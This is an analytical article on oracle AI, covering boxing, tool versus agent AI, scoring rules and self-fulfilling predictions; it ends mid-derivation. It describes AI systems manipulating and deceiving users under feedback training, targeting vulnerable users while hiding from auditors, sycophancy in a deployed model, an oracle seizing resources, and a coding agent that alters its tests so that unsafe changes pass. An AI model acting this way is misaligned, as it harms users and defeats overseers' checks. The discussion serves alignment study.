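# Oracle AI: the alignment problem of systems that only answer questions, and whether impact measures can separate informing from steering

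## What an oracle AI is and what it was meant to solve

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions. It controls no machinery, money or network connection. A person asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. Pocket calculators and search engines already work this way within narrow limits, but the term usually refers to a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual work. Researchers proposed the oracle as a partial solution to the alignment problem, the problem of giving an AI system goals that match what people want.

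The standard treatment of the idea is *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines an Oracle AI as one that takes no action in the world apart from answering questions. After reviewing ways to control such a system, the paper concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion paper, makes the stronger claim that oracles are "strictly safer" than general AI. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because the companion paper itself concedes that an economy could come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody would dare to switch it off, whatever it did.

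Oracle AI was proposed in the hope of limiting what a highly capable system can do in pursuit of goals that nobody can verify. *Risks and mitigation strategies* also argues that a safe oracle should be easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. If libertarians, communists, environmentalists and religious groups each set out to build an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, each group would have to build in most of its own values, and the results would differ. If the same groups set out to build a safe oracle, they would all describe a system that stays confined and answers accurately. The paper compares the two tasks using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Human values take much longer to describe than the oracle's job, so by this measure the oracle is easier to specify by many orders of magnitude.

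The paper rightly cautions against taking that estimate too literally, since "answers questions accurately" is short in English because an English reader supplies the meaning of every word. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, reaches the opposite conclusion about any oracle that has goals of its own. It argues that such a system could have a deep impact on the world even through a narrow channel of text, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones, and that anyone able to specify such goals could build a friendly autonomous AI and skip the oracle. The two texts disagree about whether one can state what a harmless, accurate answer is without first stating what people value, and neither settles the question.

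Some also hoped that an oracle would serve as a research assistant. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, report the view that an oracle could let researchers put off solving value alignment and then help them design safe autonomous systems. They distinguish this kind of oracle from a more modest one, a component that a larger AI system consults on a single subject. Their example is computer algebra software, which they treat as a primitive oracle for mathematics.

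### Limiting what a system can do, and shaping its goals

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on controlling very capable AI, divides safety measures into capability control, which limits what a system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to achieve. The simplest form of capability control is physical confinement, or "boxing". It is useful because engineers understand it well and it prevents the system from causing harm through machinery or networks.

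A box can't block the answers, though, because an oracle is useless if nobody reads them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system still affects the world through what it tells people. In Bostrom's example, a user asks for a plan to achieve some result and then follows it. If the plan meets the letter of the request in a disastrous way, the outcome is the same as if the system had carried out the plan itself.

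Some precautions involve checking the oracle's answers. If an answer is hard to find but easy to check, as with a mathematical proof, even an oracle that nobody trusts can be useful. If checking takes a lot of work, the operators can check a random sample, chosen after the oracle has answered, and infer the reliability of the rest. Bostrom also suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, keeping them apart, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. Agreement would be some evidence of honesty, because dishonest oracles could each give a different false answer. These precautions help least against a deceptive oracle, which could answer correctly on exactly those questions where it predicts that people can check. *Risks and mitigation strategies* rates such checks as probably too uncertain to rely on.

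Bostrom thinks an oracle's goals may be easier to get right than those of other systems, because they can be comparatively simple: give truthful, non-manipulative answers and otherwise have little impact on the world. He calls this approach domesticity. A domestic oracle might work only from a stored snapshot of the internet and within a fixed number of computational steps. But an oracle with the goal of maximising its accuracy over all the questions it will ever be asked has a reason to nudge people towards easier ones. Bostrom's remedy is to give it one question and the goal of answering that one, let it terminate, and reset the machine before the next.

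He then raises the difficulty of defining "impact", which programmers would have to do in terms of the objects they believe the world contains. Physicists once believed in phlogiston and absolute simultaneity, and a superintelligence might likewise discover that some of the programmers' categories are mistaken. It would then be unclear what a limit on impact required of the system.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

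Bostrom compares the oracle with three other designs, which he calls "castes". A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly over very long periods. A tool, like a spreadsheet or a flight control system, is software that is not designed to pursue goals.

| Caste | What it does | Does confinement apply? | Does domesticity apply? |
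|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Fully | Fully |
| Genie | Executes a command, then waits | Partially | Partially |
| Sovereign | Acts on an open-ended mandate | No | Mostly not |
| Tool | Runs without designed-in goals | Perhaps, depending on the implementation | No rating |

The castes can imitate one another. A genie commanded only to answer questions behaves as an oracle, and an oracle can replace a genie if someone asks it for step-by-step instructions and follows them. Bostrom concludes that the castes differ in which precautions a designer can apply, not in what they ultimately make possible.

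Bostrom does not endorse ranking the oracle as safest, followed by the genie and then the sovereign, though he would if precautions were all that mattered. An oracle gives great power to its operator, who may be corrupt or unwise, whereas designers could build a sovereign that gives no person or group special influence. He also worries that domesticity creates a gap between the system's goals and its sponsor's. A machine whose goal is to give correct answers, or to have low impact, ranks possible futures differently from the people who built it, and he thinks one could argue for allowing no such gap, however small. He also suspects that the apparent safety of tools is an illusion, a point that is part of a longer dispute about "tool AI".

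Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, instead classes oracles as a subtype of genies, treating question-answering as one more task performed on request. It also observes that people often assume an oracle is boxed, even treating the study of oracles and of boxed oracles as the same subject. But boxing is about confining a system's surroundings, whatever job the system does. Tightly limiting the questions an oracle can answer also removes much of its appeal. A related Arbital entry describes an oracle that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. According to the entry, people might be able to build it safely, but nobody can see how to use that ability to save the world.

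### An agent with the goal of answering, or a mere mechanism

The word "oracle" can mean either a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent that can act only by answering, as Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 15*, part of her online reading group on Bostrom's book. An agent here is a system that selects its actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal. The LessWrong wiki further divides oracles by how they work. A predictor takes in data and returns probabilities for future data, a question-answerer computes a reply to a stated question, and an advisor computes what its users ought to do. According to the wiki, an advisor is no easier to make safe than a friendly autonomous AI, because working out what people ought to do involves all of human values.

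Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, doubts that a powerful system could use the mechanism. In a passage that Grace quotes, he argues that correct answers are a tiny fraction of all possible replies. To find one, a system must plan how to acquire knowledge, distil what it observes and pick out the right reply. All of that is optimisation, a search among options for those that score best on some criterion. On his account, a system that does this has goals, whatever its makers call it. Question-answering seems goal-free to people only because they don't notice their own goals when someone asks them the time.

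The argument shows that a good oracle contains a great deal of optimisation, but it shows much less about the criterion by which the oracle selects its answers. In *Superintelligence 16*, her post on the following week's reading, Grace imagines a tool that hears what a person plans to do and describes the major consequences. The tool optimises, because it finds an apt description among a vast number of possible ones, but it selects that description for its accuracy and not for its effect on the world. Selecting an answer because of what will happen after someone reads it is steering. Neither Yudkowsky's passage nor Grace's example can settle whether a very capable system can select for accuracy without drifting into steering.

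Today's language models do not fit neatly on this scale. A chatbot without tools answers questions with text, as an oracle does. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a paper on people's reliance on such models for subjective personal questions, put the same users' prompts to seven models and found that GPT-5.5 replied in the manner of an oracle more consistently than the others, including on prompts that did not call for it. Another language model did the scoring, and "oracle" there describes a way of answering, not a safety design. But developers train these models on people's ratings of their answers as well as on accuracy, so human reactions are part of the criterion. Models also increasingly take actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools in coding, customer service and data analysis. In Bostrom's terms, a model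 that carries out an instruction with tools and then waits for the next one is a genie.

### Utility, reward, counterfactuals and proper scoring rules

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. An agent with utility function U considers each available action a and takes the one with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(s given a) × U(s)

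The sum is over outcomes s, and P(s given a) is the probability of s if the agent takes action a. For an oracle, the actions are answers. If U depends only on whether the answer is correct, and giving the answer doesn't affect whether it is correct, then the answer's effects on readers don't change the result, but they can if U depends on anything readers can change.

Reward is a number that an operator or an automatic scoring program gives the system after it acts. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, the system adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Designers decide what earns reward and when it arrives, and Armstrong and O'Rourke use that freedom in their two designs. One rewards the oracle only when nobody reads its answer, and the other restricts it to a short list of answers.

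A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened under conditions that did not hold, such as "this year's harvest would have been larger without the drought." Any statement that an answer changed something involves a counterfactual, because it compares what happened with what would have happened if people had received a different answer or none.

A scoring rule turns a forecast and the eventual result into a number, and a proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts. For a quantity F and a reported value o, Armstrong and O'Rourke call a rule proper if its expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The usual example is the quadratic rule, which gives a score of −(F − o)², or equivalently a loss of (F − o)². If a forecaster believes rain has a probability of 0.7, and F is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, then reporting 0.7 gives the forecaster the highest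 expected score.

- Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.
- Reporting 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

In general, if the true probability is p and the report is q, the expected loss is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster can't change the first term, which comes from the uncertainty of the weather. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. If p is 0.7, exaggerating to 0.9 or hedging to 0.5 adds 0.04 to the expected loss.

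Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. One example is a rule that uses the distance between forecast and result as the loss. With p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. An honest report of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.42 and a false claim of certainty has one of 0.30, so a system trained on this rule would learn to overstate its confidence.

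Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to construct proper rules. The score is g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where g is any smooth, strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards throughout, and g′ is its slope. If m is the expected value of F, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the graph at o. The tangent lies below the graph everywhere except at o, so the expected score is greatest when o = m. With g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)², which is the quadratic rule plus F².

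That extra term is harmless only if the forecaster has no influence over F. The same assumption underlies the worked example, where p stays at 0.7 while q varies. The assumption is safe for rain, but not for the failure of a bank whose depositors read the forecast.

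## How choosing an answer becomes choosing an outcome

A forecast that a bank will fail can help to make it fail, and a forecaster whose score depends on the result then has some control over its own score. The main argument for worrying about oracles generalises this point. It concludes that a system that can act only by answering may still optimise the world, and it has four premises:

1. People who read an answer act differently because of it.
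2. Training, or the system's own search, selects answers that score well.
3. The score depends on the state of the world after someone has read the answer.
4. The selection is strong enough to pick up the connection between answers and their effects.

If all four are true, the system comes to favour answers that change the world in ways that raise its score, even if nobody gave it a goal of having influence.

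A little algebra shows where the influence comes in. Let S(a, s) be the score for answer a when the world afterwards is in state s. The expected gain from giving answer b instead of answer a is

Σ P(s given a) × [S(b, s) − S(a, s)] + Σ [P(s given b) − P(s given a)] × S(b, s)

The first sum is the gain from fitting the same world better, and the second is the gain from bringing about a different world. If a training process uses the total, it rewards both gains equally.

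The gain can come entirely from influence or entirely from accuracy. Suppose the score is 1 if the user clicks "thumbs up" and 0 otherwise, and that an honest answer pleases 60 per cent of users while a flattering one pleases 85 per cent. The score depends only on the user's state after reading, so accuracy matters only to the extent that it pleases the user. The first sum is therefore zero, and the whole gain of 0.25 comes from influence. Now suppose an instrument scores the answer by comparing it with the measured boiling point of a compound. No answer changes the boiling point, so the second sum is zero and the whole gain comes from accuracy.

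### How well the premises hold up

It is hard to deny that any oracle worth building would change people's behaviour through its answers. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* illustrates this with Google Maps. The program only lists routes, but it lists them for people to drive, and when very many people do, traffic patterns change. Traffic can get worse through Braess's paradox, in which an extra road slows everybody down because each driver takes the route that is best for that driver alone. This example establishes influence but not steering. If a route planner ignores the congestion it causes, its routes affect traffic but were not selected for that effect.

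Selection for a high score is also nearly universal in AI, but what the score evaluates varies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it evaluates outcomes and deontological if it evaluates the system's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people did. A language model's initial training is imitative. The model predicts the next piece of a text that somebody has already written, so its predictions can't change that text. Yet Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could play the part of an agent after only this training. A model can therefore learn to steer by copying people who steer, without being rewarded for the results.

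The premise about the score is the most open to challenge, and the boiling-point case shows that the argument fails without it. But the argument fails only if the answer can affect neither the fact nor the score. If the instrument is replaced by a person who reads the oracle's explanation and judges whether it is right, the answer can change that judgement even though the boiling point stays fixed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions. Persuasion could not change the correct answers to those questions, but it still changed the ratings. When scores are added up over many questions, an oracle can also raise its total by nudging people towards easier questions, as in Bostrom's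 example.

The argument requires much less capability when training selects the answers than when the system searches for them itself. A system that searches for high-scoring answers as it responds must model its reader well enough to predict what each reply will lead to. But if a model's replies vary at random during training and the ones that happen to influence people score higher, training strengthens whatever produced them, even if nothing in the model represents the reader.

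An oracle can optimise the world by searching for better means of answering, by selecting answers for their effects, or by supplying plans that others carry out. Each possibility depends on different assumptions, so a precaution against one may not prevent another.

### Searching for better means of answering

The earliest of these arguments applies even if nobody reads the oracle's answers. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that a system with the goal of answering questions must form subgoals, namely choosing efficient ways to solve problems, improving its own code and acquiring the information it needs. A question about the spread of a disease, for example, is easier to answer with more data and faster computers. If the system searches over ways to get these as well as over candidate answers, some of the best-scoring plans will begin with taking over hardware or making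 measurements. In the usual extreme example, the oracle turns the planet into computing equipment to become slightly more certain of its answer. The essay also mentions an easier way to score well, filling the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions.

This risk remains even when the answer is a fixed fact. More computing power helps a system find the factors of a large number just as it helps it forecast share prices, and the system benefits before anyone reads its answer. The relevant precautions are limits on the search itself, such as the stored snapshot of the internet and the fixed number of computational steps that Bostrom proposed for a domestic oracle.

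Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2012, thought the worry about information-gathering had a simple answer. In a critique of the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, he proposed that a program should treat its existing data as fixed. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces this part of the critique, in which he adds that if more data would help, the program can print out what it suggests collecting and why. People could then give it more freedom to collect data, one domain at a time, as experience showed which human checks were unnecessary.

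That works if programmers write the search by hand and can leave data collection out of it. Gwern doubts that the most capable systems will be built this way. A system learns and infers better if it can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run. Gwern argues that there are many layers between an algorithm and its environment rather than a hard boundary, and that the more of them an algorithm can control, the more it can do. A clever enough planner might also discover dangerous subgoals while working out how to plan. Gwern makes a persuasive case that developers will be tempted to allow this control, but a weaker one that they couldn't limit it. Choosing which words of a question to concentrate on affects nobody outside the machine, whereas running an experiment does, and an ordinary program can enforce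 a cap on computing time.

### Selecting answers for their effects

The four premises describe selection by effects, which researchers have been able to test since companies began training language models on people's reactions. Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round of further training, the model held conversations with a second language model, which played the user and rated them. The researchers then updated the first model using the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which is how companies usually get feedback from the public. The conversations began from 128,000 different prompts, lasted one or two exchanges and fell into four settings.

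| Setting | The simulated user | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as use drugs | Encouragement | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, and cannot see that the booking tool has failed | No mention of an error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
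| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | A good experience after trying it | To omit the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The advice setting is closest to the abstract argument because the rating depends on what the user does after reading the answer. The model learned to greatly raise the share of users who took the harmful action. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, since it assumes that users end up enjoying the harmful action. The booking setting doesn't need that assumption. Real users often cannot see whether a tool has worked, and they blame the model when it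 reports a failure.

The researchers also tested a version of the therapy setting in which only 2 per cent of users rewarded bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still did so when the descriptions no longer stated that these users were gullible. Training produced this behaviour because treating the two groups differently earns the highest total score. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would rarely come across the harmful ones.

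The researchers mixed in standard safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove problematic conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about successful bookings and started manipulating users by discouraging them instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A filter that removes only the recognisable kinds of steering leaves the reward for steering in place, so training moves towards the kinds the filter misses.

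Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often did not change, and when 2 per cent of users were susceptible, they no longer differed from the original model's. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning first, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers do not conclude from this that the model intended to manipulate, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its output.

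The experiment shows that ordinary training on ratings can select for steering without anyone intending it, but its support for the argument is limited. Language models played all the users, and the researchers note that a trial with real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They repeated the result with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small compared with the systems companies now deploy. They did not find steering over long periods. When they used conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm was not significantly higher than with one or two steps. They expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective, which is plausible but still a prediction.

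A commercial case followed within months, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI said, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

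The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that neither the usual evaluations nor small user trials gave any warning of the problem. It also reports that some expert testers were uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI went ahead because of the good results. Trials that ask users what they like are a poor check on a model that training has pushed towards being liked.

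This episode is weaker evidence about causes than the experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and nobody outside the company could vary them separately. The Decoder also mentions ChatGPT's new memory feature, which strengthened the effect. But the episode removes one doubt about the simulations, whether real users' clicks push a model in the same direction. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by Willison, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Short-term feedback also limits how far ahead the model is rewarded for steering. A click made seconds after reading rewards a change in the reader's mood. Only a score collected weeks later would reward changes in what the reader went on to do, so a company that lengthened the delay to discourage flattery would be rewarding influence over a longer period of the user's life.

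Paid raters are a somewhat safer source of reward than users. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages and history give the model enough information to find that person's particular weaknesses.

### Answers that are plans

Many of the most valuable questions ask for a plan. When people or software carry out the plan, as in Bostrom's example, the optimisation that produced it affects the world through their actions, even if nobody rewarded the oracle for how readers reacted.

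Karnofsky's 2012 critique contains the best-known defence of such systems, which he called "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* he reduces the difference between tools and agents to their instructions. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. An agent then executes that action. A tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the best action, its probable intermediate effects, and other actions that also scored well. Since neither step instructs the tool to maximise anything in the world, Karnofsky saw no reason to expect its summary to deceive.

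Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an oracle as the Singularity Institute discussed it, which he took to be either a hostile agent in a box or an agent carefully built to wish to be helpful. A tool has no wishes, and although it may misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, the user can see the ranking. *Tools versus agents*, another forum post on the distinction, gives the example of asking a system to prevent human suffering. The system finds one plan that kills everybody and another that cures all diseases and makes people young and immortal. On Karnofsky's definitions, an agent would execute whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would show both plans to someone who could see what was wrong with the first.

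Yudkowsky replied the same year that the safety of this arrangement depends on steps that sound simple in English but are hard to program. One is searching for a plan. Google Maps can score any route it considers, but no program can examine every option for a hard problem, so the plan it finds reflects the shortcuts in its algorithm as well as the user's wishes. Another is summarizing the plan for the user. A chess computer's full reason for moving a pawn is a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold as promised. Its designers will want explanations that people can understand, so the program will have to choose explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs.

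In an illustration Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies with great confidence that death is near and unavoidable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no treatment cost.

A comment beneath *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* finds the same difficulty inside the program. To score an action, the program has to predict what would happen if people carried it out, or if the program displayed it. Suppose one treatment always works but looks so strange that only one doctor in ten would follow the recommendation, and another works half the time and every doctor would use it. If the program predicts the results of carrying out each treatment, the strange one scores 1 and the familiar one 0.5. If it predicts the results of displaying them, the strange one scores 0.1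 and the familiar one still scores 0.5. A program that predicts the results of displaying treatments selects for what doctors will accept, and if it can also choose its wording, it can score higher by making the strange treatment sound ordinary. Karnofsky's tool is safe from this only if its designers can guarantee that it predicts the results of carrying out its recommendations. A system that learns its predictions from records of what followed its past recommendations is likely to drift towards predicting the results of displaying them.

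In a 2025 online forum exchange, one side made the stronger claim that an oracle is as much an agent as any other system unless people never act on its outputs. The other side replied that agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when someone tries to prevent them. To do this, a system has to change its outputs according to the response it expects. An oracle that answers by a criterion such as truth gives the same answer whatever the reader intends to do with it. This suggests testing a system by holding the question fixed, varying what the reader will do with the answer, and checking whether the answer changes. The reply set aside self-fulfilling predictions, where the true answer itself depends on the response.

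The reply seems right about ordinary questions of fact, and acting on a true answer does not turn its source into an agent. The opponent then asked about a user who requests code for a robot and installs whatever the oracle returns. Such an oracle can pass the test, since the code need not depend on whether anyone installs it, but the robot may still do great damage. The optimisation enters through the question, because the user asks for whatever scores best on their description of success. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's original post, made a similar point about plans that people follow without understanding the reasons for the steps. Driving directions are probably fine, but someone who carried out a complicated enough scheme could take over the world without realising it.

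*Dreams of Friendliness* had already described the choice this leaves a designer. If an oracle ignores the consequences of its answers, it will not warn people that a plan destroys something they value. To warn them, it needs a specification of what they value, and providing one is the problem the oracle was supposed to avoid. Karnofsky's tool is a compromise that lists consequences and lets the user judge them. It works as long as the list is short enough to read and includes the consequence that matters.

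Even if tools are safer, people may not keep them as tools. Gwern gives an economic reason. By Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, making the software infinitely fast can only double the system's speed, and a firm that removes the overseer will outcompete firms that keep one. Human checking also becomes less useful as the software improves. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, players mainly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

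Gwern's other reason is that agents should also be better at answering questions. An agent can always refrain from acting and so match a tool, and it can do better where actions such as gathering data help. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when to refrain, and that experience may be expensive or dangerous to acquire. Gwern also accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the shift to agents. Karnofsky had anticipated the argument from competition. He answered that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent to gain power would be unlikely to stop for a theory of safe goals either, so the remedy was security measures against such people. The two positions are compatible. Gwern's argument is about what people will choose to build, and it does not show that a tool left alone turns into an agent.

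### Capable agents and imperfect proxies

Both a rating and a user's description of success are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want. Marklund and colleagues argue that even small errors in a proxy lead to catastrophe when the agent is sufficiently capable, and they prove it under stated assumptions.

In their model, a designer's true preferences give every outcome a reward between −1 and 1. The agent doesn't know these preferences. It has a proxy, fixed in advance, and knows its environment well enough to choose the policy that maximises expected proxy reward. The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the preferences. For example, an untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best expected result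 of competently maximising a reward function that contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot doing this would rearrange the world according to an arbitrary pattern. They assume that the primordial value is at least zero, and they have in mind a case where it is close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They count performance below a threshold somewhere between the two as catastrophic.

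Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the true preferences the proxy has to contain if performance is to stay above the threshold:

bits required ≥ (1 / p) × D(v, e)

Here v is the threshold, and e is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward at that baseline. D(v, e) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities v and e, which measures how different the two distributions are. It equals v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e)) and grows as e approaches zero. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. If p is small, the proxy has to identify a long list of safe outcomes, roughly 1/p of them, because any single one will probably turn out to be unattainable.

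The amount of information the proxy needs depends on the sizes of these numbers. With v = 0.5 and e = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. That is a lot to specify about one's preferences, but not obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues give a far larger estimate for a coding agent. They suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. But the terabytes measure a complete record of one outcome, whereas D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome from all the others. For D to reach even a trillion bits, e would have to be smaller than 1 divided by 2 to the power of a trillion. The theorem is sound without their estimate, but the claim that no designer could ever supply enough information depends on that estimate or a similar one.

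The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a second version in which outcomes fall into groups that each share one reward. It argues that the requirement may remain just as large, but this argument assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes within a group are equally attainable. The theorem also assumes that the designer's preferences are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, which is doubtful because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves.

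Their example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software, with a proxy that counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most recorded cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which lowers the count, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. An agent acting at random would be unlikely to get a single change accepted, so the danger comes from competence. Designers can correct any such failure once they identify it, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

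An oracle could produce the same result by recommending the looser limits to an engineer who accepted them, but the model does not include such an engineer. If readers reject many bad recommendations, maximising a wrong objective does less damage, the gap between the two baselines narrows, and the theorem implies less. The theorem does not apply to an oracle whose score compares its answer with a fact it cannot influence, because that score evaluates the answer directly and the theorem covers rewards that depend only on outcomes.

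A further theorem, Goldilocks' Law, gives some hope for weaker optimisation. For any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy of that size and a level of optimisation pressure that together do better than the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies are not all equally good in the true environment. Developers already limit this pressure by keeping a model close to its earlier version during training or by stopping training early. But the theorem proves only that a suitable level exists, and a developer cannot tell from a rising proxy score alone when the system has passed it.

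Marklund and colleagues say their results apply to any objective that the industry's present methods produce. But developers often fix a model's parameters before release, and a model with fixed parameters is not explicitly maximising anything when it answers a question. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether such a model behaves as though it were still pursuing the objective from its training.

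## Predictions that change what they predict

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because people can react to a published forecast in ways that make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a forecaster can allow for the reaction in advance, by looking for a number that will still be right after everyone has heard it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument the same year about election polls, which can change how people vote.

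In the simplest case, a forecaster announces a probability p for a single event, such as a bank failing within the year. The reaction function f(p) is the probability that the bank fails after this announcement. The forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that it is still correct after depositors have read it and reacted.

Whatever probability p the forecaster announces, the true probability f(p) lies between 0 and 1. The graph of f therefore starts on or above the diagonal line f(p) = p and ends on or below it. If the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to many quantities at once. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), they relied on every variable staying within bounds and on the relations between variables being continuous.

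Without continuity, a self-consistent forecast may not exist. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes an event that always happens if the forecast is below 0.5 and never happens otherwise. A traffic jam would behave this way if every driver avoided the road whenever the forecast reached 0.5. A forecaster who corrected each forecast to match the last outcome would alternate between 1 and 0 forever. The paper brought the problem into machine learning, where researchers now call a prediction "performative" if it influences what it predicts.

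Even when a self-consistent forecast exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. He also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension, in which an imperfect public forecast of a crop's price keeps that price from ever settling. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

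The shape of f depends on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a busy road are hermits. A forecast of heavy traffic reduces traffic, so f slopes downwards and can cross the diagonal only once. With trackers, such as depositors in a bank run, f slopes upwards and may cross the diagonal several times, because a forecast of failure makes failure more likely. Credit scoring may work the same way. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale, who argue that labelling someone a credit risk raises their cost of borrowing and so makes insolvency more likely.

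### How a false forecast can earn the best score

Suppose f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The event has a probability of 0.2 if the oracle announces 0, and 0.8 if it announces 1. Setting p equal to 0.2 + 0.6p gives p = 0.5, the only self-consistent forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the expected loss is

f(p) × (1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))²

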